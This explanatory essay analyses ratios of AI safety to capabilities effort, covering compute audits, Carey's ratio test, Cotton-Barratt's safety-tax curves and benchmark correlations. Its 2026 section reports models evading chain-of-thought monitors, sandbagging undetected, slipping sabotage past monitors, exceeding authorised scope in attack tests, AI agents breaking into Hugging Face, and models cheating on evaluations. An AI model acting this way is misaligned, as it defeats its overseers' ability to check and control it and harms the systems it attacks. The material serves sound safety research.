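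Anyone auditing safety's share would also need a rule for work that many projects rely on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that a developer count all the compute that went into a finished system, including the compute used for earlier models it builds on. That suits a regulator who wants to know how much compute a particular system took, but it works badly for measuring safety's share because it counts the same compute more than once. If a safety team spends 5 units of compute studying a model that took 1,000 units to train, this method assigns 1,005 units to the safety project and the same 1,000 to every product built on that model. An auditor of shares has to count each chip-hour once, and training a general-purpose model belongs under capabilities even if the safety team later needs the model.

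Access may be the easier part of outside checks on safety's share. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and let them monitor figures such as the compute shares. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also provides for independent auditors, but according to Gan it sets no amount of compute for safety research, so those auditors have no share to check.

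Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error is probably larger than Anthropic's safety share, which is at most 6% and probably nearer 3% or 4%. Such an audit might not distinguish a company that does no safety research from one that does twice as much as Anthropic.

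The same error hardly matters for Dean and Larsen's purpose, which is to limit capabilities research. In their example, a slowdown cuts that research from about two thirds of compute to 20%, and an auditor who is wrong by six points will still notice the cut. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, had also considered a minimum share of compute for outside customers, a use of chips much easier to recognise than safety research.

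A cap on capabilities work also changes who has to prove how a doubtful project should be classified. Under a minimum for safety work, the company gains from calling a project safety work, and the auditor has to prove that it isn't. Under a cap with Dean and Larsen's convention, a doubtful project counts as capabilities work until the company shows otherwise. Some good safety research then falls under the cap because it also makes models more capable, and a laboratory short of capabilities compute may drop it. That loss seems acceptable if the aim is to slow development, but not if the aim is to get as much safety research as possible.

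Whether a ratio can be enforced therefore depends heavily on which ratio it is. A cap on capabilities compute looks workable once companies keep proper logs. A minimum of a few percent for safety research does not, at the accuracy Dean and Larsen hope for, though outsiders could still learn something about one company over time from a published figure if the company kept its labels the same. A minimum of a third is more workable than that but less so than the cap. If a company reported 33% with an error of six points, its true share would be at least 27%, far above anything in the table, though part of that could be relabelled product work.

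Even with perfect labels, the auditors would be measuring only chip-hours. A laboratory short of its minimum in December could run the same safety experiment a thousand times before the end of the year, and every hour would count toward that minimum.

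## Ryan Carey's argument for the safety-to-capabilities ratio

Measuring safety's share of AI work is useful only if the outcome depends on that share. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety researcher Ryan Carey described a simple model in which the outcome does depend on it. The post was published no later than 4 May 2022, the date of one of its replies. Carey was asking when safety researchers should worry about capability spillover, meaning progress in capabilities that results from safety work.

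### The model and its test

Each researcher adds an amount s to safety and an amount c to capabilities, so one person's work can count towards both. Everybody's contributions together come to S for safety and C for capabilities. The outcome is good if

S > C/k

and bad otherwise, where k is a constant. The required ratio of safety to capabilities is therefore 1/k. If k is 20, the world needs more than one unit of safety for every 20 units of capabilities, or a ratio above 5%.

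Now suppose that a new project adds s and c to a world that already has S and C. It raises the ratio if

(S + s)/(C + c) > S/C.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves sC > Sc, which is the same as s/c > S/C for any project that adds something to capabilities. So a project helps if its safety-to-capabilities ratio is higher than that of the rest of the world, which is Carey's test.

Carey supposes that 3% of the world's AI work goes to safety, so S is 3 and C is 97. A project that adds one unit to each raises the ratio from 3/97 (3.1%) to 4/98 (4.1%). The test is very easy to pass in such a world. A project that adds 32 units of capabilities and one unit of safety still raises the ratio slightly, while one that adds 33 units of capabilities lowers it.

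Carey concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about spillover and a bit more about how much they contribute to safety. The arithmetic supports him. If the project above avoided all spillover, the ratio would rise from 4.08% to 4.12% (4 to 97). If the project and its spillover both doubled, the ratio would rise to 5.05% (5 to 99).

Carey makes an exception for people whose work could have an unusually large effect on capabilities. Some researchers might fixate on dangerous schemes outside current methods, such as AI that improves itself. Others might study when powerful AI will arrive, discover what drives progress, and start a wider trend towards riskier research. He also imagines a future in which someone from the safety field launches a large AI project for the government.

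The test separates helpful projects from harmful ones, but it is not useful for ranking them. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and no capabilities has an infinite ratio, while one that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities has a ratio of 10. Yet the first brings the world's ratio to 4.1% and the second brings it to 13.3%.

### How the chance of success rises

If everyone knew k, they would know whether the world's ratio was high enough, and going from 3.1% to 4.1% would make no difference unless the requirement lay in between. Carey therefore brings in uncertainty, suggesting that diminishing returns could justify log-uniform beliefs about both the capabilities work needed to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual tasks a human can) and the safety work needed for a good outcome. Within the range of those beliefs, he says, a linear increase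 in the ratio gives a linear increase in the chance of safe AGI.

That last step looks wrong, as a short derivation that is not in his post shows. Suppose the required ratio lies somewhere between a and b, with a log-uniform belief over that range. The world's ratio r is high enough if it exceeds the requirement, and the chance of that is

log(r/a) / log(b/a).

This has the same form as Cotton-Barratt's formula for a problem of unknown difficulty. The chance is linear in the *logarithm* of the ratio, so every doubling adds the same amount. If the range is thousandfold, each doubling adds log 2 / log 1000, or about 10 percentage points. Carey's straight line would need a uniform belief, under which the required ratio is as likely to be between 90% and 91% as between 1% and 2%.

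The table compares the two beliefs, assuming the required ratio lies between 0.1% and 100%. The chances follow from this assumption.

| Safety to capabilities | Ratio | Chance of success, log-uniform belief | Chance of success, uniform belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 97 | 3.1% | 50% | 3% |
| 4 to 98 | 4.1% | 54% | 4% |
| 6 to 97 | 6.2% | 60% | 6% |
| 1 to 2 | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

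Under the log-uniform belief, the first three extra units of safety are worth ten percentage points, the same as raising the ratio from 1:2 to 1:1. Under the uniform belief, those three units are worth only three points, but each further unit is worth just as much. Someone who holds the log-uniform belief should therefore care much more about raising the ratio from 3% to 10% than from 50% to 57%.

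Carey's wording also allows separate beliefs about the two amounts of work. If the amounts are independent and each has a thousandfold range, doubling the ratio adds at most about 10 percentage points. The gain is largest in the middle and smaller towards either end. None of this affects his test, which only requires a higher ratio to be better than a lower one.

### The average ratio or the required ratio

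Ozzie Gooen replied that beating the average cannot be enough, because if the average participant does a lot of net harm, someone who does only a little is still not doing good. He also pointed to an earlier model that sets a different standard.

Gooen and Shovelain set out that model in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They assume that a fixed amount of research remains before somebody can build AGI, and another fixed amount before somebody can build friendly AGI, whose values humans would favour. If the AGI research is finished first, the AI will be unfriendly. They define the friendliness ratio as the remaining friendly-AI research divided by the remaining AGI research. If 2,000 units of friendly-AI research and 200 units of AGI research remain, the ratio is 10, and a project helps only if it produces more than 10 units of friendly-AI research for each unit of AGI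 research. Of their three invented projects, a rat simulation produces 6 units and fails, while a mathematics paper that produces 11 and some technical advocacy that produces 14 pass.

In Carey's example, a project may add up to 32 units of capabilities for each unit of safety, compared with at most a tenth of a unit in Gooen and Shovelain's.

Suppose the required ratio of safety to capabilities work is 1 to 10, the world has 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, and a project adds 1 unit of safety and 20 of capabilities. The ratio rises from 3.1% to 3.4%, so the project passes Carey's test. But the safety work required rises from 9.7 units to 11.7, while the supply rises only from 3 to 4. The shortfall therefore grows from 6.7 units to 7.7, which is the kind of result Gooen complained about.

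The right test depends on what people don't know (this argument appears in neither post). Suppose they know how much safety and capabilities work everyone else will eventually do, but not the required ratio. A project then changes the outcome only if the required ratio lies between the old overall ratio and the new one, so the project should raise the overall ratio, as Carey says. Now suppose they know the required ratio but not how much work everyone else will do. The project then changes the outcome only if the others finish close to the threshold, and it helps only if its own ratio exceeds the required one, which is Gooen and Shovelain's test.

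Nobody knows either quantity, so it makes sense to concentrate on futures in which the result is close. Another commenter on Carey's post similarly proposed comparing a project with the rest of the world's total contributions over time, and giving more weight to futures in which one's work could make more difference. If humanity barely solves the problem, it may well be because the world shifted sharply towards safety late on.

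For example, imagine one future that ends with 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, and another in which a late surge in safety work brings the totals to 40 and 60. A project that adds 1 unit of safety and 10 of capabilities raises the ratio from 3.1% to 3.7% in the first future but lowers it from 67% to 59% in the second. If the outcome is close enough for the project to matter only in the second future, the project is harmful, even though its own ratio of 10% is about three times today's average. The commenter objects to using today's 3% as the standard. Carey's totals accumulate over time, and most of the safety work may still be to come.

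### Whether the requirement grows with capabilities effort

A third commenter doubted that even a very high ratio of safety to capabilities researchers would be safe, since 100 capabilities researchers might still kill everyone before 10,000 safety researchers had a plan to prevent it.

Carey could reply that k is less than 1/100. The formula would then fit this case, but it also applies to fields of other sizes. If 100 capabilities researchers require 20,000 safety researchers, then one requires 200, and 10,000 require two million. This scaling would make sense if every piece of capabilities work created new safety work, as every new building needs its own inspection, but it makes little sense if there is one problem to solve and anyone can use the solution once it exists.

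Suppose solving the safety problem takes 50,000 researcher-years and building a dangerous system takes 400. The 100 capabilities researchers finish in four years, by which time the 10,000 safety researchers have done 40,000 researcher-years of work, 10,000 short of what they need. Safety researchers would have had to outnumber capabilities researchers by 125 to 1. If the dangerous system takes 1,000 researcher-years instead, they have ten years, and a ratio of 50 to 1 is enough. The required ratio depends on how hard the two problems are, so hiring more capabilities researchers doesn't change it.

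Hiring them does bring the date forward. If twice as many people can do the work in half the time, a fixed ratio can therefore still be right for a problem of fixed size, as it was for the imaginary laboratory. *A note about differential technological development* criticises the argument that two units of alignment progress justify one of capabilities progress, and holds that some alignment work is serial, meaning that its steps must be done in sequence.

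Gooen and Shovelain assume fixed amounts of research throughout, so their ratio is of this kind. Carey's inequality, taken literally, means required safety rises with every unit of capabilities effort, but his remark about the amount of work needed to reach AGI suggests he may also have had fixed amounts in mind. Required safety could also rise faster or slower than capability, as Cotton-Barratt has modelled.

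A fixed requirement can be very demanding for a small group. Gooen and Shovelain imagine a venture that takes responsibility for making AGI friendly while the rest of the world continues capabilities research. As an invented example, suppose the friendliness ratio is 10 and outsiders produce 50 units of AGI research a year and almost no safety research. The venture then has to produce more than 500 units of safety research a year, plus ten for each unit of AGI research it leaks. Gooen and Shovelain called the numbers in their own example "a bit depressing". They hoped that their estimates of the remaining work might be wrong in a helpful direction, and that organisations could share risky findings with one another without publishing them.

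Both models also assume that safety work leaves other people's capabilities work unchanged. The third commenter doubted this too, arguing that if safety researchers only ever conclude that something is unsafe, capabilities researchers will carry on, or do even more capabilities work so that they can "help" with safety. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a laboratory that responds to safety work by taking more risk. Under some assumptions this cancels the benefit completely, and under others more safety work makes survival *less* likely.

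If the ratio of safety work to capabilities work is 3 to 97, it would take a little over 32 extra units of capabilities work to cancel one extra unit of safety work. An obscure theoretical paper is unlikely to lead to that much extra capabilities work, but a technique that removes the main obstacle to releasing a product might. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a related worry, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They think the field should guard against this in future, but in 2022 they were more concerned that many companies had no credible safety effort.

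### The balance of a single method

Carey leaves open how to measure s and c for a particular piece of work. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's preferences. People argue over whether the technique is alignment or capabilities, and the post counts it as both. The criticism is that the technique helps a lot with the alignment companies need to sell products, but not much with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. So the ratio can look good or bad depending on which harm people care about.

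The post also predicts that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment will usually look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough that they can tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. Carey's test would make such a story very easy to tell, since any project with less than 32 times as much capabilities as safety would pass.

Hendrycks and Mazeika set a stricter standard. They want each method to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and they would prefer safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities at all. For image models, they measure general capabilities by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

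Their example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Image models that score higher on ImageNet also tend to be better at it, so part of the improvement comes from general progress in models. A method that raises both scores along the usual trend makes a model no safer than it would have been by default, so only improvement beyond the trend counts. This affects how to measure s in Carey's model, because researchers could report a large gain in safety from a project whose s is zero.

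Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to produce better models. They also reject the argument that a well-intentioned laboratory should race ahead of its competitors. They doubt that it could reliably keep a large lead, and think spending more on safety might reduce risk more.

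This is good advice for a researcher choosing between two equally valuable projects, only one of which has spillover, but worse advice if avoiding spillover means doing much less for safety. In Carey's model, it would be a large loss to give up the project that adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities for the one that adds 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities.

### Altman's ratio of progress

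In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, because progress on one often requires progress on the other. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He added that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases".

Altman's ratio compares progress, while a staff or compute ratio compares effort, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company doubles its safety staff and keeps its capabilities staff the same size, but new tools make each capabilities researcher three times as productive. The ratio of effort doubles, while the ratio of progress falls by a third. Progress is closer to what matters, and a company that found a much better safety method could raise the ratio of progress without hiring anyone.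 But progress is much harder to measure, and Altman gave no unit for safety or capabilities progress.

Altman also gave no target, so a rise from 1% to 1.1% would satisfy his statement. Suppose the required ratio is 10%, and the actual ratio starts at 3.1% and grows by a tenth each year. It increases every year, as Altman wants, but doesn't reach 10% until the thirteenth year.

His point about capable models is a more serious challenge to Carey, whose model adds up contributions and doesn't allow for capabilities work making later safety work more productive. If better models do help safety researchers, a project with a poor ratio today could still be good for safety in the long run. Hendrycks and Mazeika would tell safety researchers to wait for others to build those models, but OpenAI could hardly follow that advice because it is one of the companies building them.

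*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* later quoted Altman's sentence to criticise his reported plan to expand chip production enormously. But more chips need not lower the ratio. If safety and capabilities researchers each got ten times as much compute and made ten times as much progress, the ratio would stay the same. The stronger complaint about the plan is that it would leave much less time before researchers reached dangerous systems.

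## Cotton-Barratt's model of safety needs that change with capability

In a 2024 post on what he calls safety tax functions, Owen Cotton-Barratt describes a family of curves that includes both Carey's proportional requirement and Gooen and Shovelain's fixed one. He noticed that people sometimes talk about alignment as a problem to be solved, after which the spending can stop, and sometimes as a safety tax, a constant fraction of resources that must go to safety forever. Both descriptions can be true of the same technology if the amount of safety it needs depends on how capable it is.

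### Problems that end and problems that continue

Let C be the capability of a dangerous technology and S the level of safety needed to avert the risk at that capability. In a once-and-done problem, S rises until somebody finds a solution and then levels off, because applying the solution takes almost no resources. Cotton-Barratt's examples are error-correcting codes, which solved the problem of noisy signals, and fire-resistant building materials, which also work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. In an ongoing problem, S keeps rising, as in computer security, where advances in the underlying technology keep giving attackers new ways in.

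Most real problems are probably mixtures, including the ones Cotton-Barratt uses as pure cases. Error-correcting codes permanently reduce efficiency by a small amount, and individual security holes often have clean fixes even though new ones keep appearing.

Comparing S with C requires a common unit. Cotton-Barratt measures each level by the expected work needed to reach it, in dollars or researcher-months. Both are therefore stocks, accumulated over time, rather than flows. He admits this is a bit messy, because the totals combine one-off research with the work of applying its results to every system, and the curve depends on how much of each people do.

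When S and C are measured in the same unit, the safety tax is S divided by C, and a constant tax of 10% is a straight line through the origin on a graph of S against C. Cotton-Barratt instead plots the tax against capability, using a logarithmic scale for capability so that the graph can cover periods whose budgets differ by orders of magnitude. On this graph, a constant ratio is a flat line, which is one of many shapes the requirement could take.

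To take an example that is not in Cotton-Barratt's post, suppose a once-and-done problem needs 50 units of safety work, and systems are already dangerous when capabilities effort reaches 100 units. A laboratory that follows a 10% rule has done only 10 units of safety work by then. It doesn't reach 50 until capabilities effort reaches 500, so it is exposed from 100 to 500. By 1,000 it has done 100 units, twice what the problem needed. A laboratory that did the 50 units at the start and then stopped would have been safe throughout, with half as much safety work by that point.

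If systems become dangerous only at 500, the 10% rule supplies the 50 units just when they are needed. The size of the problem is the same in both cases, so whether the rule works depends on when the danger begins.

The next table adds two more invented curves. In the mixed case, the problem requires 40 units once and then 2% of capabilities effort forever. In the accelerating case, required safety effort grows with the square of capabilities effort (C²/5,000).

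| Capabilities effort | Supplied by a 10% rule | Needed, once-and-done | Needed, mixed | Needed, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 42 | 2 |
| 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 240 | 20,000 |

At 500, the 10% rule is exactly right for all three, so a laboratory that checked its requirement at that point could not tell whether it was about to spend twenty times too much or twenty times too little.

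A 10% rule is right at *every* level only if required safety is proportional to capabilities effort, as in Carey's formula. But someone can defend a fixed ratio without believing that. Cotton-Barratt reads the flat lines as policies, and consistently devoting 10% to safety is enough if the requirement never rises above the 10% line. Bengio and colleagues could say that they mean a third as a generous upper bound on the requirement, in which case what matters is how high the curve gets.

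### The peak and what comes after it

Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to typically rise to a peak as capability grows, then fall to a steady level. A powerless technology needs almost no safety work. Once the technology is mature, with nothing important left to discover about it, the tax is constant and covers only the work of running it safely. In between, the tax is usually highest because it also has to cover unfinished safety research. There could be several peaks, or none higher than the long-run level if researchers finish the safety research early.

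Cotton-Barratt lists four features that determine how hard it is to keep safety investment high enough, in what he guesses is their order of importance.

The first factor is how high the safety tax peaks. If it never exceeds 0.1%, the world should have a fairly easy time, but if safety ever needs a thousand times as much investment as capabilities, the world will need very serious coordination.

How suddenly the peak arrives also matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capabilities effort goes from 500 to 520 units while required safety effort jumps from 50 to 80. The cumulative tax rises only from 10% to about 15%, but the laboratory has to do 30 units of safety work alongside 20 of capabilities work, so safety takes 60% of its effort in that period. A laboratory that planned its hiring around the cumulative figure would be badly short of people.

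How long the peak lasts matters because people may be more willing to pay for something that looks like a one-off. He lists the long-run level last, and it matters because competition can, over time, reduce any spending that a rival can avoid.

The order seems right for a world government that can move resources at will, but less obviously right for companies. Researchers take years to train, so a sudden rise to 30% might be harder to meet than a gradual rise to 60%.

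### Degrees of risk, and what the model leaves out

The model so far treats the technology as either safe or unsafe. To represent degrees of risk, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, each showing how much safety investment is needed to keep risk below a given level as capability grows. Someone who expects the world to invest a certain amount in safety can read across the graph at that height to see how much risk this implies at each level of capability.

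Cotton-Barratt expects the contours to lie close together where people understand a technology well and extra safety is mostly a matter of redundancy. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. For example, 50 units of work might bring the risk down to 1% in each of two problems. In the well-understood one, 45 units leave a risk of 10% and 55 units cut it to 0.1%. In the other, 5 units leave a risk of 10% and it takes 500 to reach 0.1%. Falling 5 units short of 50 multiplies the risk by ten in the first problem but raises it only to about 1.1% in the second, if risk changes smoothly between the contours. A precise target therefore makes much more sense for the well-understood problem. Widely spaced contours may also move closer together as people learn how hard the problem is, provided that they can tell whether their work has succeeded.

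Cotton-Barratt lists several things his model leaves out. The leading systems may need higher standards than others, and how dangerous they are may depend on how far ahead they are. Capability and safety each have many parts, and a new technical approach could make earlier safety work less relevant. Capability may also arrive in jumps, which would change what a pause to let safety catch up looks like. Some safety work can begin only at a certain level of capability, and some takes time that more money can't shorten, which is the problem of serial work.

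That last omission affects the 50-unit example. If 30 of the units are experiments on systems that don't exist until capabilities effort reaches 400, the laboratory that tried to do all 50 at the start could have finished only the other 20. It would then have to pause capabilities work at 400 to do the remaining 30.

### Safety properties that improve with capability

Cotton-Barratt does not provide a measured curve for AI. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, gives the best reason to think that part of the safety requirement will be met without dedicated effort. It found that more capable chat models also tended to score higher on a supposed test of alignment.

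They ranked the models by general capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. They then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that a more capable model always did better on the safety test, and −100% that it always did worse. As a check, they repeated the comparison using training compute for the 21 of the 26 models where they could estimate it, and mostly got similar results.

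The correlations run from one extreme almost to the other:

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Absence of discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
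| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave the problems these measure alone, since bigger models will probably do better on them anyway, and to work on problems that will persist or get worse. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more inclined to agree with whatever the user thought. The researchers suggest that scale tends to improve models' knowledge but not their behaviour, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

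In Cotton-Barratt's terms, some components of required safety fall towards zero as capability rises, while others increase. The decreases don't offset the increases, because a model that truthfully explains how to grow a pathogen is still unsafe. Ren and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable.

They also describe how an ongoing problem could become a once-and-done one. If a widely adopted training method makes robustness rise with scale, researchers can work on something else.

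The study is weaker as evidence about *effort*. Developers had already given these chat models some safety training, and the companies with the largest models may have done more of it, so part of a positive correlation could reflect that extra work. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models was safe enough. People use better models for more tasks, so total errors can rise even when the error rate falls. If a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the number of tasks it handles rises from 1,000 to 100,000, it makes 1,000 errors instead of 50.

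The correlations can also change over time. In the 2024 data, more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. By late 2025, UK government testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement but notes that every system tested was still vulnerable. Models had become more resistant as they became more capable, presumably because companies worked on their safeguards.

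There is also a theoretical argument that one cost of safety should shrink as models grow. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, uses "tax" in a different sense, for the capability that a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. The theory assumes that a model represents safety and each of its abilities as directions in a space with d dimensions. The closer the safety direction lies to the abilities, the more a change in one disturbs the others. Young derives a tax rate between 0 and 1 of roughly

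τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ comes from abilities that are inherently bound up with safety, and m is the number of abilities that overlap with it only because the space is crowded. With 100 such abilities, going from 1,000 dimensions to 10,000 cuts the second term from 0.1 to 0.01. But if the larger model also has ten times as many of these abilities, the term stays at 0.1. And τ₀ doesn't shrink at all. This looks a lot like Cotton-Barratt's mixed case, although it is a theorem about idealised models, and the cost of finding out how to train a model safely doesn't appear in it.

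### Evidence from 2026 that newer models need more

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. One way to supervise such a model is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works toward an answer or action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past them. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought can be monitored.

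OpenAI obtained these results largely by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. They still matter for required safety, because a monitor that was good enough for Sol may not be for Astra, in which case somebody has to develop another method of checking.

In the same overview, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than Sol and much harder to jailbreak, and that in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes these improvements to new robustness training and to changes in both the pretraining data and the grading of the model's behaviour in later training, so they shouldn't be counted as a by-product of greater capability. It has also added monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant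 compute cost". That cost grows with use, so it is part of the long-run level of the tax and will continue after the research is finished.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Astra and older OpenAI models through simulated security tests and looked for attacks on targets outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older Sol in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block this activity, and it warns that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

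Those three numbers suggest a steep rise, but OpenAI found the opposite trend between Sol and Astra in its own test of whether models stay within their authorised scope. In that test, also run without production safeguards, OpenAI reports that Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI based the test on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers are most likely to have trained against failures they already know about, so Astra could have learned to avoid this one without becoming safer in unfamiliar situations. AISI's result deserves more weight in judging how much safety is required, although AISI also drew on earlier incidents and says that spotting new kinds of failure remains an unsolved technical problem.

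OpenAI's next release reversed one of the improvements. In November, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviewed OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reported alignment scores similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, more signs that the model knows when it is being tested, and a greater ability to evade monitoring in some tests. It also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible for a model that recognises tests, but it is an inference, and it would be hard to say what score could count against it.

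Defending networks against AI attacks is the clearest case of a safety requirement that rises with capability. It is an ongoing problem of the kind Cotton-Barratt had in mind, and the requirement can rise suddenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while Sol, an earlier model, failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't mean that well-defended organisations are now helpless. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to treat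 any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

### Why a few models cannot fix the curve

Cotton-Barratt's curve shows how much safety work is needed at each level of capability, while a failure rate measures how far the work done fell short. Plotting the failure rates of GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra against capability therefore wouldn't reproduce the curve. Suppose Sol needed 50 units of safety work and received 48, while Astra fell 10 units short and so failed more often. Astra may have needed 80 units and received 70, or it may have needed the same 50 as Sol and received 40 because OpenAI was in a hurry. Astra's failure rate would be the same in both cases, but the need for safety work would have risen with capability only in the first.

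Successive models also differ in design, not just capability. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by this, less because of its effect on Astra's own reasoning than because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. If designs like this make models harder to monitor, the extra safety work is partly a result of the company's choice of design. A company could build an equally capable model with a different design that needs less safety work.

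Differences between developers are also hard to separate from a trend over time. AISI found that every model it tried on its cybersecurity evaluations cheated at least some of the time, but Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Results of zero are even less informative about how safety needs change with capability. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case. That result is consistent with a safety requirement that is flat or with one that is rising but hasn't yet reached the point where anything goes visibly wrong.

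Cotton-Barratt guesses that the AI safety tax will be highest when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, so all of these models may come before the peak. We can't work out the peak's height from data collected before it, just as we couldn't work out the table's row for 10,000 from its row for 500. Measurements may also get worse as systems approach the peak, if models become better at recognising tests.

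The 2026 results make it hard to believe that AI safety is a once-and-done problem that someone has already solved. They are much weaker evidence that the *ratio* of safety effort to capabilities effort, the safety tax, should rise. If capabilities effort triples between two models and required safety effort doubles, the newer model needs more safety work, but the safety tax falls by a third. To plot even one point on Cotton-Barratt's curve, a developer would have to fix a level of risk, then record how much safety work it took to bring a new model down to that level and how much capabilities work went into the model. OpenAI has described the compute needed to monitor Astra as significant, but plotting a point would require the actual amount.

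## A problem of fixed but unknown difficulty

Some people think of alignment roughly as mathematicians think of an unproved theorem. On this view, solving it takes a certain amount of insight, and hiring another thousand capabilities researchers doesn't increase the amount needed, although it may leave less time to find it. On Cotton-Barratt's graph of safety needs, alignment would then be a once-and-done problem, except that nobody knows how much work it takes.

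Cotton-Barratt had studied that complication ten years earlier, in his 2014 post on unknown difficulty. His examples include nuclear fusion, Goldbach's conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) and writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to a part of alignment. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, a hard task whose cost is easy to estimate. He warns against judging a whole problem from its parts, because one sub-question may account for almost all the difficulty. A field that has solved nine of ten alignment problems may therefore have done 90% of the work or 1%.

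### What each doubling buys

The log-uniform belief in that post is a simplification. Cotton-Barratt expects a very uncertain person's real belief to form a smooth, broad hump on a logarithmic scale, which he approximates with a flat box. In his example, the approximation is never off by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

His formula for the chance of success assumes that the work the problem needs is equally likely to fall anywhere between x and y units on a logarithmic scale. That range is log(y/x) wide, and z units of work cover log(z/x) of it. The chance that z units are enough is therefore log(z/x)/log(y/x), which rises linearly with the logarithm of z.

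Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years.

| Total safety work (researcher-years) | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 43% |
| 4,000 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 50,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100% |

Each doubling adds about ten percentage points. The last ten points take 50,000 researcher-years, fifty times as many as the first 33.

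The formula has no term for capabilities effort, so a world with 1,000 researcher-years of safety work has a one-in-three chance of success whether it employs ten thousand capabilities researchers or a million.

The growth of the safety field does matter. If 600 people start from a total of 1,000 researcher-years, their first year adds almost seven points. After ten years at the same size, another year adds little more than one point. To keep adding ten points every two years, the total has to double every two years. Cotton-Barratt points out that when returns are logarithmic, exponentially growing resources produce steady progress. He cites new drug approvals in the US, which have roughly followed that pattern. A laboratory that ties safety to a fast-growing capabilities budget would get this steady progress, but so would one that doubled its safety staff on the same schedule and left its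 capabilities budget unchanged.

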